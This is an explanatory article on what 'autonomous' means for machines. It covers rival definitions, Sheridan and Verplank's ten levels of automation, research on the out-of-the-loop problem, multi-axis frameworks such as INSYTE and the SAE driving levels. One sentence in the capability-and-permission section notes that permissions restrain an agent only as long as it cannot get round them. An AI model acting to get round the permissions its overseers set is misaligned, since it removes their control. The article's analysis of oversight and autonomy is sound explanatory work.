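# Autonomous artificial intelligence: what the term means, how autonomy is graded, and what current systems do on their own

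## What "autonomous" means when said of a machine

Autonomy, from the Greek words for "self" and "law", is primarily a property of people and communities. A patient who makes her own decisions about treatment has it, and so does a region that runs its own affairs. In philosophy, ethics and law, as the University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020) explains, it means making one's own rules of conduct and following them, and even people fall short of it when they are ill or under duress. Engineers borrowed the word and use it in a much weaker sense, usually for a machine that performs some task without real-time interaction with a human operator, while designers and operators still set the goals. Examples include driverless trains, some drones and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. People who argue about autonomous machines often misunderstand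 each other because they have different senses of the word in mind.

"Automatic" and "automated" are also easily confused with "autonomous". A toaster is automatic because it responds the same way every time, raising the bread when the timer runs out. A dishwasher is automated because it does a job a person used to do, and that would be true whether or not it made choices of its own. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the engineers' sense because it finds its way round a room its makers never saw, with nobody steering it. The terms can overlap, since the vacuum cleaner also automates sweeping. Some writers use "autonomous" more loosely. *Machine Autonomy* (Ezenkwu and Starkey, 2019), a survey of definitions, cites an author who called even a remotely controlled robot autonomous.

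### Four questions about a robot vacuum cleaner

Calling the vacuum cleaner autonomous leaves four things unspecified. The first is whom or what it is independent of, because autonomy is always from someone or something. The cleaner may run without its owner but still depend on the manufacturer for software updates and on a neighbour to free it from the curtains.

Autonomy also depends on the task. The cleaner steers itself, but somebody else may have to empty and repair it. The University of Queensland explainer gives the example of an aircraft that holds its course and altitude with a simple autopilot and navigates with a better one, but still needs people to refuel it. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, make the same point with a car that drives itself but leaves the radio to its passengers. They conclude that autonomy belongs to single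 functions. They think it is safe to call a whole system autonomous only if all its functions are, and not autonomous only if none are.

Autonomy depends just as much on conditions, which Kugele and colleagues illustrate with a vacuum cleaner. They call a cleaner "intermittent autonomous" if it runs until it gets stuck and then waits for rescue. It is "eventually autonomous" if it learns to move on different floors and avoid crashes until it no longer needs rescuing. It is "fully autonomous" if it needs no help from the start, which may be possible in a room whose floors and obstacles the designers fully anticipated. The same cleaner can therefore be fully autonomous in a bare room but not in a cluttered one.

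The three express this mathematically by treating the user's input as a stream with one slot for each time step. Full autonomy means that every slot is empty, and eventual autonomy means that every slot is empty after some point. With intermittent autonomy, input keeps recurring, and they measure its degree by α, the share of slots without input up to a given time. A machine that needs a person every second minute has an α of 0.5. One that needs a person every millionth minute, about once every 1.9 years, has an α of 0.999999. They acknowledge that α reflects how often messages arrive but not how much each one contains. A pilot who tells an aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane leaves far more to it than one who dictates coordinates, altitudes and speeds, and the number of messages captures only part of that difference.

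Finally, a machine's autonomy depends on what people permit it to do. An owner can bar the cleaner from a room it could clean perfectly well. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than the agency let them do. Because failure would have been so expensive, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them instead.

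### Rival definitions

Most definitions in the research literature can be read as differing in what they require a machine to be independent of.

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) defines autonomy as independence from the operator. An autonomous system works "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Wooldridge and Jennings meant this definition to be easy to meet. Autonomy is one of four properties in their weak notion of an agent, along with communicating with other agents, responding to changes in the environment and taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. An ordinary background process on a computer could have all four.

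In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) require independence from the designer, calling a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". Suppose a clockmaker knew that a customer would fly from California to Australia on a certain day, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to be the clockmaker's. In a footnote, they acknowledge the common meaning, "not under the immediate control of a human", and say that theirs is stronger. They had a practical reason for this, since a system that relies on built-in assumptions works only as long as those assumptions hold. For example, a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. A later edition of the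 chapter adds the example of a vacuum cleaner that learns to predict where dirt will appear and so does better than one that cannot learn.

These two ways of thinking give very different results for clocks. Kugele and colleagues admit that an alarm clock technically reaches one of their two highest grades, because nobody needs to touch it once it is set. Russell and Norvig hold that a clock that runs entirely on built-in knowledge lacks autonomy.

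Ezenkwu and Starkey go further and make learning a minimum condition for autonomy, together with perception, action, awareness of context and decision-making. They deny that a robot which only drives on motorways or vacuums floors is completely autonomous. Their test is to put a system in an unknown domain, with suitable sensors and actuators, and see whether it learns to cope without changes to its algorithm. This seems too strict for classifying actual machines. They themselves accept Bradshaw's earlier point that nothing, people included, can perform every task in every circumstance.

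*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) treats autonomy as independence from other people's goals. It defines an object as a set of possible actions and a set of perceivable features. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's. An unused cup is just an object, but it becomes an agent when someone uses it to store coffee. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, a standing desire or preference from which it generates goals, as greed might generate the goal of robbing a bank. Some agents must generate their own goals, because if every agent got its goals from another, the chain would never start. Autonomy in this sense has no degrees. A later chapter, *Autonomy* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe), accepts independence, which does come in degrees, as a useful practical approximation. It denies that the two are the same, since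 an agent that needs help to reach a goal it chose is still autonomous.

Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that autonomy is a single property. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine with more freedom than it can handle invites what they call over-trust. The Mars rovers, which can do more than they are allowed to, are an example of under-reliance.

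In the oldest and most demanding sense, which comes from Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will gives itself the law on which it acts. In the tradition that follows him, moral autonomy means governing oneself by principles one recognises as binding. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) contrasts this with the usual assumption in AI and robotics that an autonomous agent works towards a fixed goal without human guidance. Kant's sense also differs from Luck and d'Inverno's. A robber who acts on greed has generated a goal, as their sense requires, but Kant would not have called him autonomous, because he was governed by greed rather than by a law he gave himself.

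### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

The term "AI agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more plainly, as software that includes one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. An agent acts through tools, which are other software it can use to search the web, run code or click a button. This section applies the definitions of autonomy to an agent that a programmer has told to fix a fault in some code.

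| What autonomy requires | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct intervention, some control of its own state | First half yes, second half barely | Yes, during a game | Yes, between the user's messages |
| Behaviour that comes from its own experience | No | Depends on how it came by its skill | Partly |
| Goals of its own | No | No | Subgoals, at most |
| Self-sufficiency and self-directedness | High on both, for one small task | High on both, at the board | Depends on the task and the permissions |
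| Giving itself the law | No | No | No, on the usual view |

The definitions differ most over the thermostat. Bradshaw and colleagues say it has "an admirable degree" of both their qualities within its limited job. It does not qualify under Russell and Norvig's definition, even though it senses the temperature and responds, because what a system has perceived must also change how it acts later. They imagine a chess program that looks up every move in a table its designer has filled in beforehand. The table would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries, so nobody could build it, but the program would respond to every position on the board. They still say it would have "no autonomy at all", because the designer has already worked out the best actions. A thermostat that learned when the household gets up would have a little autonomy under this definition.

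Russell and Norvig's definition grades a machine's autonomy by where its knowledge came from, not by how well it reasons with that knowledge. A chess program that taught itself by playing therefore has much more autonomy than one that searches through millions of positions but judges them by a formula that experts wrote. The second program scores low, even though it can find moves its programmers would never have found, because the knowledge behind its formula came from the experts.

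Their definition is hard to apply to the AI agent. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, not from rules that someone wrote down. It is unclear whether training counts as the system's own experience or as knowledge the developer put in beforehand, though the developer's choice of data and method favours the second reading. During a task, however, an agent that reads an error message and changes its plan is acting on what it has perceived. The agent therefore probably has considerable autonomy within a task, but much less from one task to the next unless it keeps a memory or its developers train it further.

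Luck and d'Inverno's definition makes autonomy depend on having motivations that generate goals. Programs, they write, lack such motivations and so are only agents. Their example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations: fitting tyres, keeping its power up and avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it stops fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. Many robot vacuum cleaners do the same, and in both cases an engineer decided that a low battery should have that effect. Luck and d'Inverno leave open how motivations produce goals, which makes it difficult to tell a goal the machine generated from one its designer installed indirectly. The same difficulty arises with the coding agent. If it decides to write a test before touching the fault, it has set itself a goal, but that goal serves the programmer's. Goal-setting autonomy in the full sense would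 mean choosing or changing the goal it was given.

### AutoAI, a design for a system that improves its own algorithms

Making a system autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense would mean removing the designer's knowledge from it piece by piece. *Review of the state of the art in autonomous artificial intelligence* (Radanliev and De Roure, 2022) proposes such a design, called AutoAI. The design starts from AutoML, a family of tools that automate parts of building a machine-learning model. AutoAI would prepare the data, work out which of its features will be useful to the model, set the hyperparameters (values that control how the model learns) and choose the model, all of which a specialist would otherwise do.

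In the first phase, the system takes in raw data from open sources and small devices, and learns to recognise and discard data that an adversary has polluted. In the second, it turns the raw data into features by generating many candidates and keeping the useful ones. If this fails, it falls back on genetic programming, which encodes candidates as artificial "chromosomes", scores them and improves them over successive rounds. The third phase searches for good hyperparameters, using statistical methods and methods modelled on swarms and evolution. In the fourth, the designers test existing AutoML systems, such as Auto-WEKA and TPOT, and select the most efficient for a device about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The designers call the process "self-procreating" because it is supposed to yield new and better algorithms.

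Radanliev and De Roure describe a plan and report no experiment, so their statement that AutoAI is superior to current AutoML rests on the design alone. They also expect that a version that works for one function may not work for another, and that "highly skilled AI specialists would still be required". Even a working AutoAI would be only partly independent of people, because someone would still choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it. The same is true of systems that researchers have since built. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) lists what people hold fixed in several autonomous research systems. One system is not allowed to change the data loading, the evaluator or the five-minute limit on training.

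### Capability, permission and agency

A system's capability is what it can do when allowed to try, and its granted autonomy is how much its developers or users let it do without asking. Feng and colleagues base their account on this distinction. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat this as a deliberate choice that developers can make without changing the model, tools or environment. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. A high score on a benchmark of completed tasks is therefore no evidence of how much an agent does unasked, and they want evaluators to measure capability and autonomy separately.

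The separation between autonomy and capability is useful but imperfect. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy. One reason is that people hand over more to a system that rarely fails. Capability also affects whether permissions work, because a permission restrains an agent only as long as the agent cannot get round it.

Some writers treat agency as a third concept. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" covers whatever prompts a program to act. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background doing calculations that nobody checks. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Other authors use the two words interchangeably. In the 1995 papers, Wooldridge and Jennings treat autonomy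 as one of the properties that make something an agent, while Luck and d'Inverno treat it as an additional property that most agents lack.

It is easy to describe a machine as having intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is pointless because we already understand the switch. Such descriptions become useful when a system is too complex for a mechanical account of its behaviour to be practical.

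### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Engineers often describe granted autonomy by where the person stands relative to the "loop" in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so a coding agent proposes a command and waits. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the actions, and the programmer finds the finished work in the morning. Numbered scales of autonomy divide the same range into more levels. Usage of these terms varies. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent semi-autonomous when it has a human in the loop, but that person may do much more than approve actions, supplying what the machine cannot perceive and carrying out the task.

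Sometimes people have to be left out of the loop. NASA designed its Remote Agent software for spacecraft on distant missions, where signals take too long to travel to and from Earth for controllers to deal with an urgent fault. People can still exercise a great deal of control beforehand, and even the fully autonomous systems described by Kugele and colleagues may get their initial goals from a user.

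The position on the loop is harder to judge from a description, because a person who is entitled to step in may be unable to. Bradshaw and colleagues use the phrase "strong silent automation", which comes from their co-author David Woods, for machines that give no useful sign of what they are doing or will do next. Someone watching such a machine is formally on the loop but cannot influence the outcome if the signs of trouble come too late or not at all.

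## Undersea robots and the ten-level scale of automation

Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an operator on a ship has to use sound to steer an undersea vehicle that has no cable. In the late 1970s, Verplank calculated the resulting delay in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*. At a depth of about 5,000 feet, a signal takes one second each way. Verplank assumed that the link could carry 10,000 bits a second and that even a coarse television picture contained 80,000 bits, so the operator would get one still picture every eight seconds. The vehicle would therefore keep moving for at least ten seconds between taking a picture and receiving a command based on it.

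Verplank simulated the problem on a computer, with a course that ran along two ridges on the seabed. Using only the delayed pictures, an operator could keep to a ridge by going extremely slowly, and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures for half the course. Verplank then added a symbol to the screen that responded immediately to the joystick and showed where the vehicle should currently be. With the symbol, the whole course took three minutes and 23 pictures. The simulated sea had no currents, and Verplank described the results as preliminary.

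The moving symbol made steering easier but left every decision to the operator. The alternative was to let a computer make some of those decisions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the options for teleoperators, machines with sensors and arms that a person controls from a distance. Nobody then knew how to build a robot that could do one-off undersea jobs by itself, so the practical compromise was supervisory control, in which the operator gives instructions from time to time and the computer carries them out in between.

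A system that T. L. Brooks was developing in the same MIT laboratory shows how this worked. The operator taught a mechanical arm to remove a nut from a bolt by pressing buttons for each step. The arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the force was above a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and started again. Once the nut came free, the computer decided to stop and handed control back to the operator, who had chosen the task and the method.

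### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank needed a way to describe such mixtures. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, most people then thought of a system as either automated or not, and the two engineers proposed their levels to counter that view. In plain words, the levels are:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
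2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and warns the person early enough to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
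8. The computer does the whole job and reports what it did if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports what it did if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and also whether to tell the person.

The operator is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6, so if the operator doesn't respond, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This difference matters a great deal if the operator is ten seconds behind events.

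The scale measures more than one thing, however. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same freedom to act and differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale also has no level for a machine that combines features from different levels, such as one that asks for approval but never reports whether the action succeeded.

### Four functions instead of one

Most of the ten levels concern decisions, but a machine can also do a lot of work before and after a decision. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each function. For example, a medical system might diagnose a patient entirely by itself but leave the doctor to choose the treatment.

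NASA training slides apply the idea to equipment that helps pilots avoid collisions. A simple version displays all nearby aircraft. A more automated version displays only the aircraft that poses the greatest threat, and another tells the pilot to climb. The table compares these three versions when the pilot does the flying.

| Function | Displays all nearby aircraft | Displays only the greatest threat | Says "climb, climb" |
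|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | Low | High | High |
| Choosing an action | None | None | High |
| Acting | None | None | None |

The second version does nearly all the work of judging the danger but gives no advice on what to do about it. It would probably be at level 1 on the original scale, because the pilot has to think of the options, choose between them and fly the aircraft. That rating would make it look no more automated than the first version, even though a pilot who trusts it may never look at the other traffic, and so could miss the real threat if the equipment picks out the wrong aircraft.

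### What automation does to the operator

The worry about the pilot is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a machine work tend to lose track of what is going on, so they do badly when they suddenly have to take over. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task under five conditions, ranging from no help to full automation by an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the expert system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. More automation went with less awareness and worse recovery.

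The best evidence that this happens more widely is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, whose conclusions Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it automated the same function at a higher level, or if it also automated a later function. The experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

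Performance improved with more automation as long as the automation worked, with an average correlation of +0.51 over 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse, with an average correlation of −0.34 over nine experiments. More automation also went with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29) and lower reported workload (−0.24), though the workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

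The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice. The correlation with recovery from failure was −0.90, which suggests that people stay prepared by choosing actions themselves, even if a machine does the analysis. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever a bad recovery would have serious consequences. This advice is sensible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

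Results also differ between individual experiments. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved in a control task. In their data, situation awareness tended to be better with more automation (correlation +0.60).

A more serious objection is that most of the people in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Those four show no consistent trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator of a plant's control room. More automation improved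 the operators' awareness and made no difference to how well they did the task or how hard they found it.

Jamieson and Skraaning made the case at greater length in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), again with expert operators in a full simulator. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. The trade-off therefore seems fairly well established for people with a few hours of training on a simple task, but it is much less certain for professionals, who have practised for years and may have procedures for this kind of failure.

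### The case against levels

Some critics want to abandon levels. The US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the military stop trying to define levels of autonomy. It argued that they draw attention to the computer, when designers should be thinking about how the computer and its operators work together. Bradshaw and colleagues took a similar view the following year. One of the seven myths they list is that levels provide a sound scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. Another is that a machine can simply replace a person in part of a job. They argue that automation changes the rest of the job too, so a machine that moves up a level also gives its operators new work, such as watching for its mistakes.

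Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had described cockpit automation as a simple series of levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system separately and in many combinations, and these don't fall into any one order. The airlines eventually rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 oil industry workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

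Levels from different scales are also hard to compare, and a "level 4" ship may have little in common with a "level 4" surgical robot. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) found single scales of autonomy in use for ships, farm machinery, mines, railways, surgery and spacecraft, among others. All of them measure independence from an operator, but they define it differently. Some are based on whether the system can decide and act without intervention, some on whether it needs a person only when something goes wrong, and others on how long it can keep going.

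Shneiderman (2020) argues that a machine can gain autonomy without a person losing control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a high level of both, a combination the ten-level scale cannot express. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer can override either and decides when to take the picture.

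Defenders of levels concede some of these points. David Kaber, whose article Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, accepts that the experiments give inconsistent results, but he still finds levels useful and thinks researchers should keep them until they have something better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a concept that has produced unreliable predictions for 65 years should not be kept just because nothing has replaced it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

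The scale is still useful as a list of options, because a designer who uses it has to decide such things as whether silence from the operator means yes or no. Outside the laboratory, it has a poor record as a theory for predicting how people will perform at each level. Sheridan himself says in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design.

### Three axes and a formula

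One way to improve on a single scale is to take the difficulty of the work into account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did this with ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which rates a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. Suppose one robot crosses an empty car park, another crosses a collapsed building, and each needs help once an hour. Under ALFUS, they are equally independent of people, but the second rates higher for the complexity of its environment.

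Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, builds the difficulty into the definition itself. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G, under a set of uncertainties U, if it can achieve all the goals in the presence of all the uncertainties without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy L is then

L = M(G) × M(U)

where M(G) is a measure of the set of goals and M(U) is a measure of the set of uncertainties. Uncertainty is essential here, because a designer who knew everything in advance could program each action beforehand. It also explains why driverless trains have run in airports for years, while a car in a city is so much harder to automate. The train has a clear track and has to cope with little more than variations in the flow of passengers, but the car has to deal with weather, pedestrians and other drivers.

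Antsaklis illustrates the idea with cruise control; the numbers here are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose a basic cruise control has one goal, holding a set speed, and can manage it in four kinds of road conditions. If we simply count goals and conditions, L = 1 × 4 = 4. A better version looks ahead for steep hills and can cope with eight kinds of conditions, so L = 1 × 8 = 8. If it also keeps a safe distance from the car in front under all eight, L = 2 × 8 = 16.

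These results depend heavily on how one measures the two sets. Antsaklis suggests entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as one possibility for U. If all the conditions are equally likely, four of them have an entropy of 2 bits and eight have 3 bits. The three versions of cruise control then score 2, 3 and 6. The second version is twice as autonomous as the first by counting, but only one and a half times by entropy. Someone could also double the score by describing one goal as two. The formula is most convincing when one system can do everything another can and more, since any reasonable measure then gives the same order.

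Antsaklis deliberately leaves how a system achieves its goals out of the definition. A machine that learns and a machine that follows fixed rules have the same autonomy if they achieve the same goals under the same uncertainties. Ezenkwu and Starkey disagree, making learning a condition of autonomy. Antsaklis regards intelligence as one way to make a system more autonomous, and expects highly autonomous systems to need a lot of it.

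### Judging autonomy from behaviour

Antsaklis's formula requires knowing a system's goals. A military force that encounters an unfamiliar drone does not know its goals, but may badly want to find out how autonomous it is. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes a method based only on observation, which compares what the system does with what a person would do in its place.

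An observer records the system's actions as a sequence, looks up the equivalent human sequence in a table, and calculates the edit distance between them, which is the number of changes, such as adding, deleting or replacing an action, needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a human driver would turn left, go straight, turn right and stop, but the observed vehicle turns left, goes straight twice, turns right, goes straight again and stops. The vehicle's sequence has two additional actions, so the distance is 2. Pittman converts scores into five levels, with anything below 2 at level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 at level 2, and so on up to 5.9. This vehicle would be at level 2 or higher, because observation can establish only a minimum.

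Pittman assumes that the less a system behaves like a person, the more autonomous it is. This is hard to accept because a self-driving car that had learned to drive exactly as people do would get the lowest score, while a remotely controlled car with a drunk operator might get a high one. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical proposal and reports no test of it. The measure works only for actions that have a human equivalent in the table, and an adversary who knew the method could try to fool it.

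A simpler measure, which Pittman attributes to a 2021 article by Meakin, compares how often a system's environment changes with how often a supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor intervenes in 10 of 200 changes, the system has handled 95% of them by itself. This measure resembles Kugele and colleagues' α and has the same weakness, because it counts every intervention equally.

### Eight axes

INSYTE, the framework that Porter and colleagues propose, gives up on producing a single number. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, which fall into four pairs:

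- **Design:** how little the developers specified in advance, and how well the system adapts to change.
- **Function:** the breadth and depth of what it can do.
- **Environment:** how diverse its surroundings are, and how quickly they change.
- **Independence:** how much human intervention and how much human oversight it operates without.

The first dimension is unusual among scales of autonomy. Systems that follow written rules score low on it, systems that learn from data score higher, those that learn by trial and error with rewards score higher still, and those that get only a high-level objective score highest. Porter and colleagues included it partly because of AI agents, which often work from a short request and can handle many kinds of task.

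A user works through descriptions of the levels and plots the eight scores on a radar chart, which has one spoke for each dimension. With six levels on each of eight dimensions, there are 1,679,616 possible combinations. An airport train and an undersea inspection robot might both run without an operator, and so get the same level on a single scale. Their charts would look quite different, because the robot works in a much more varied and changeable environment. Porter and colleagues drew on 25 projects in areas such as health care, mining and shipping to develop the framework, and revised it after a first round of evaluation by outside users.

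Porter and colleagues define autonomy as independence from people, but only two of the eight dimensions measure that. The others describe the system's design, its abilities and where it works. INSYTE is therefore better at describing a system than at ranking it. If one system scores higher on adaptiveness and another on independence from oversight, the framework doesn't determine which is more autonomous, so users must decide which dimensions matter for their purpose. A regulator deciding which systems need a licence would have to make that choice first. The car industry has kept to a single scale, with six levels.

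## Driverless taxis and the six levels of driving automation

The car industry's scale comes from SAE International, a standards body that began as the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE first published the scale, numbered J3016, in 2014 and later revised it with the International Organization for Standardization. The revised version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 system for freeways and a Level 4 system that parks it, and its level at any moment depends on which is switched on.

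### How the levels work

J3016 is built around the "dynamic driving task", everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. SAE International's 2018 edition lists the task's parts as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include deciding whether to travel, where to go or which route to take, so a driverless taxi can perform all of it even though the passenger chooses the destination.

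The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds, places, times of day and kinds of weather. One of SAE's examples is a system that works only on freeways without roadworks, in slow traffic and fair weather. Fallback is what happens when the system fails or is about to leave those conditions. Either a person takes over or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", for instance by parking on the shoulder with its hazard lights on.

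Five questions then determine the level:

1. Does the system steer or control the speed continuously? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If not, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that matters there? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also handle fallback whenever necessary? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Can it do all this wherever an ordinary driver could? If not, it is at Level 4, and if so, at Level 5.

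| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

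The word "continuously" in the first question keeps some familiar equipment at Level 0. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control holds a speed without reacting to other cars. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is at Level 1.

Suppose a car in a freeway traffic jam comes to a crash scene that its system can't handle. At Level 2, the driver should already be watching and may have to act without any warning. At Level 3, the driver may have been reading. The car asks them to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. If they have fallen asleep, the car may just stop in its lane. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if everyone inside is asleep.

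A Level 3 car therefore has to deal with anything urgent itself before it hands control to the driver. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, made this point in an interview with SAE International (2021) and said that Germany had already written the requirement into law.

### Why Level 4 need not be better driving than Level 3

SAE International uses the level numbers as names for different arrangements and rejects reading them as a ranking. Its main example is the airport shuttle, which has run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where nothing gets in its way. A Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. The shuttle has the higher level only because nobody has to take over when something goes wrong.

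SAE acknowledges that the scale combines the division of work between the driver and the system with the conditions in which the system operates, although the two are independent. An accurate description therefore has to give both the level and the operational design domain, since "Level 4" alone could mean a parking system or a taxi that covers a whole city.

The level also doesn't measure performance. The manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 car does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it can't manage. Passengers can learn from the level whether the manufacturer means them to be able to sleep, but not how often the car crashes.

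The scale doesn't allow fractional levels either. Suppliers have advertised "Level 2-Plus" systems, but Wendling insists that there is no such level, because a person either has to keep watching or does not. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found a gap between what it provides and what these groups understand and need. They want SAE to keep revising the scale, but conclude that a clearly better one would be hard to devise.

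### "Autonomous" in the standard and in British law

SAE International avoids calling driving systems "autonomous". Robotics researchers originally used the word for systems that had the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people came to use it for anything automated. Some now use it only for Level 5, while others apply it to every level. SAE also objects that the word hides whether a car depends on outside help. It says a car that needs to communicate with others for important functions should be called "cooperative". SAE's last objection is that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands.

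Lawmakers still use the word "autonomous". Regulatory text from the California Department of Motor Vehicles defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one that meets the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5 in J3016, even though that standard rejects the term.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. This roughly matches the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road, while a Level 3 driver only has to respond to a request to take over.

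The Act differs from J3016 in two ways. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally", whereas SAE's levels don't assess safety, so a Level 4 car could fail the British test. The Act also affects legal responsibility, because the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives when it is driving itself.

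### Tesla, Level 3 cars and product names

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and follows a route through a city, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, so it is a Level 2 system. Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, was also Level 2. Both require the driver to monitor a machine that usually works. In experiments on automation, people with little training tend to do this badly.

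Manufacturers try to solve this problem by monitoring the driver. Wendling described how Tesla first relied on steering-wheel sensors, which some owners fooled with a weight so that they could leave the seat. In May 2021, the company announced that it would also use a camera inside the car.

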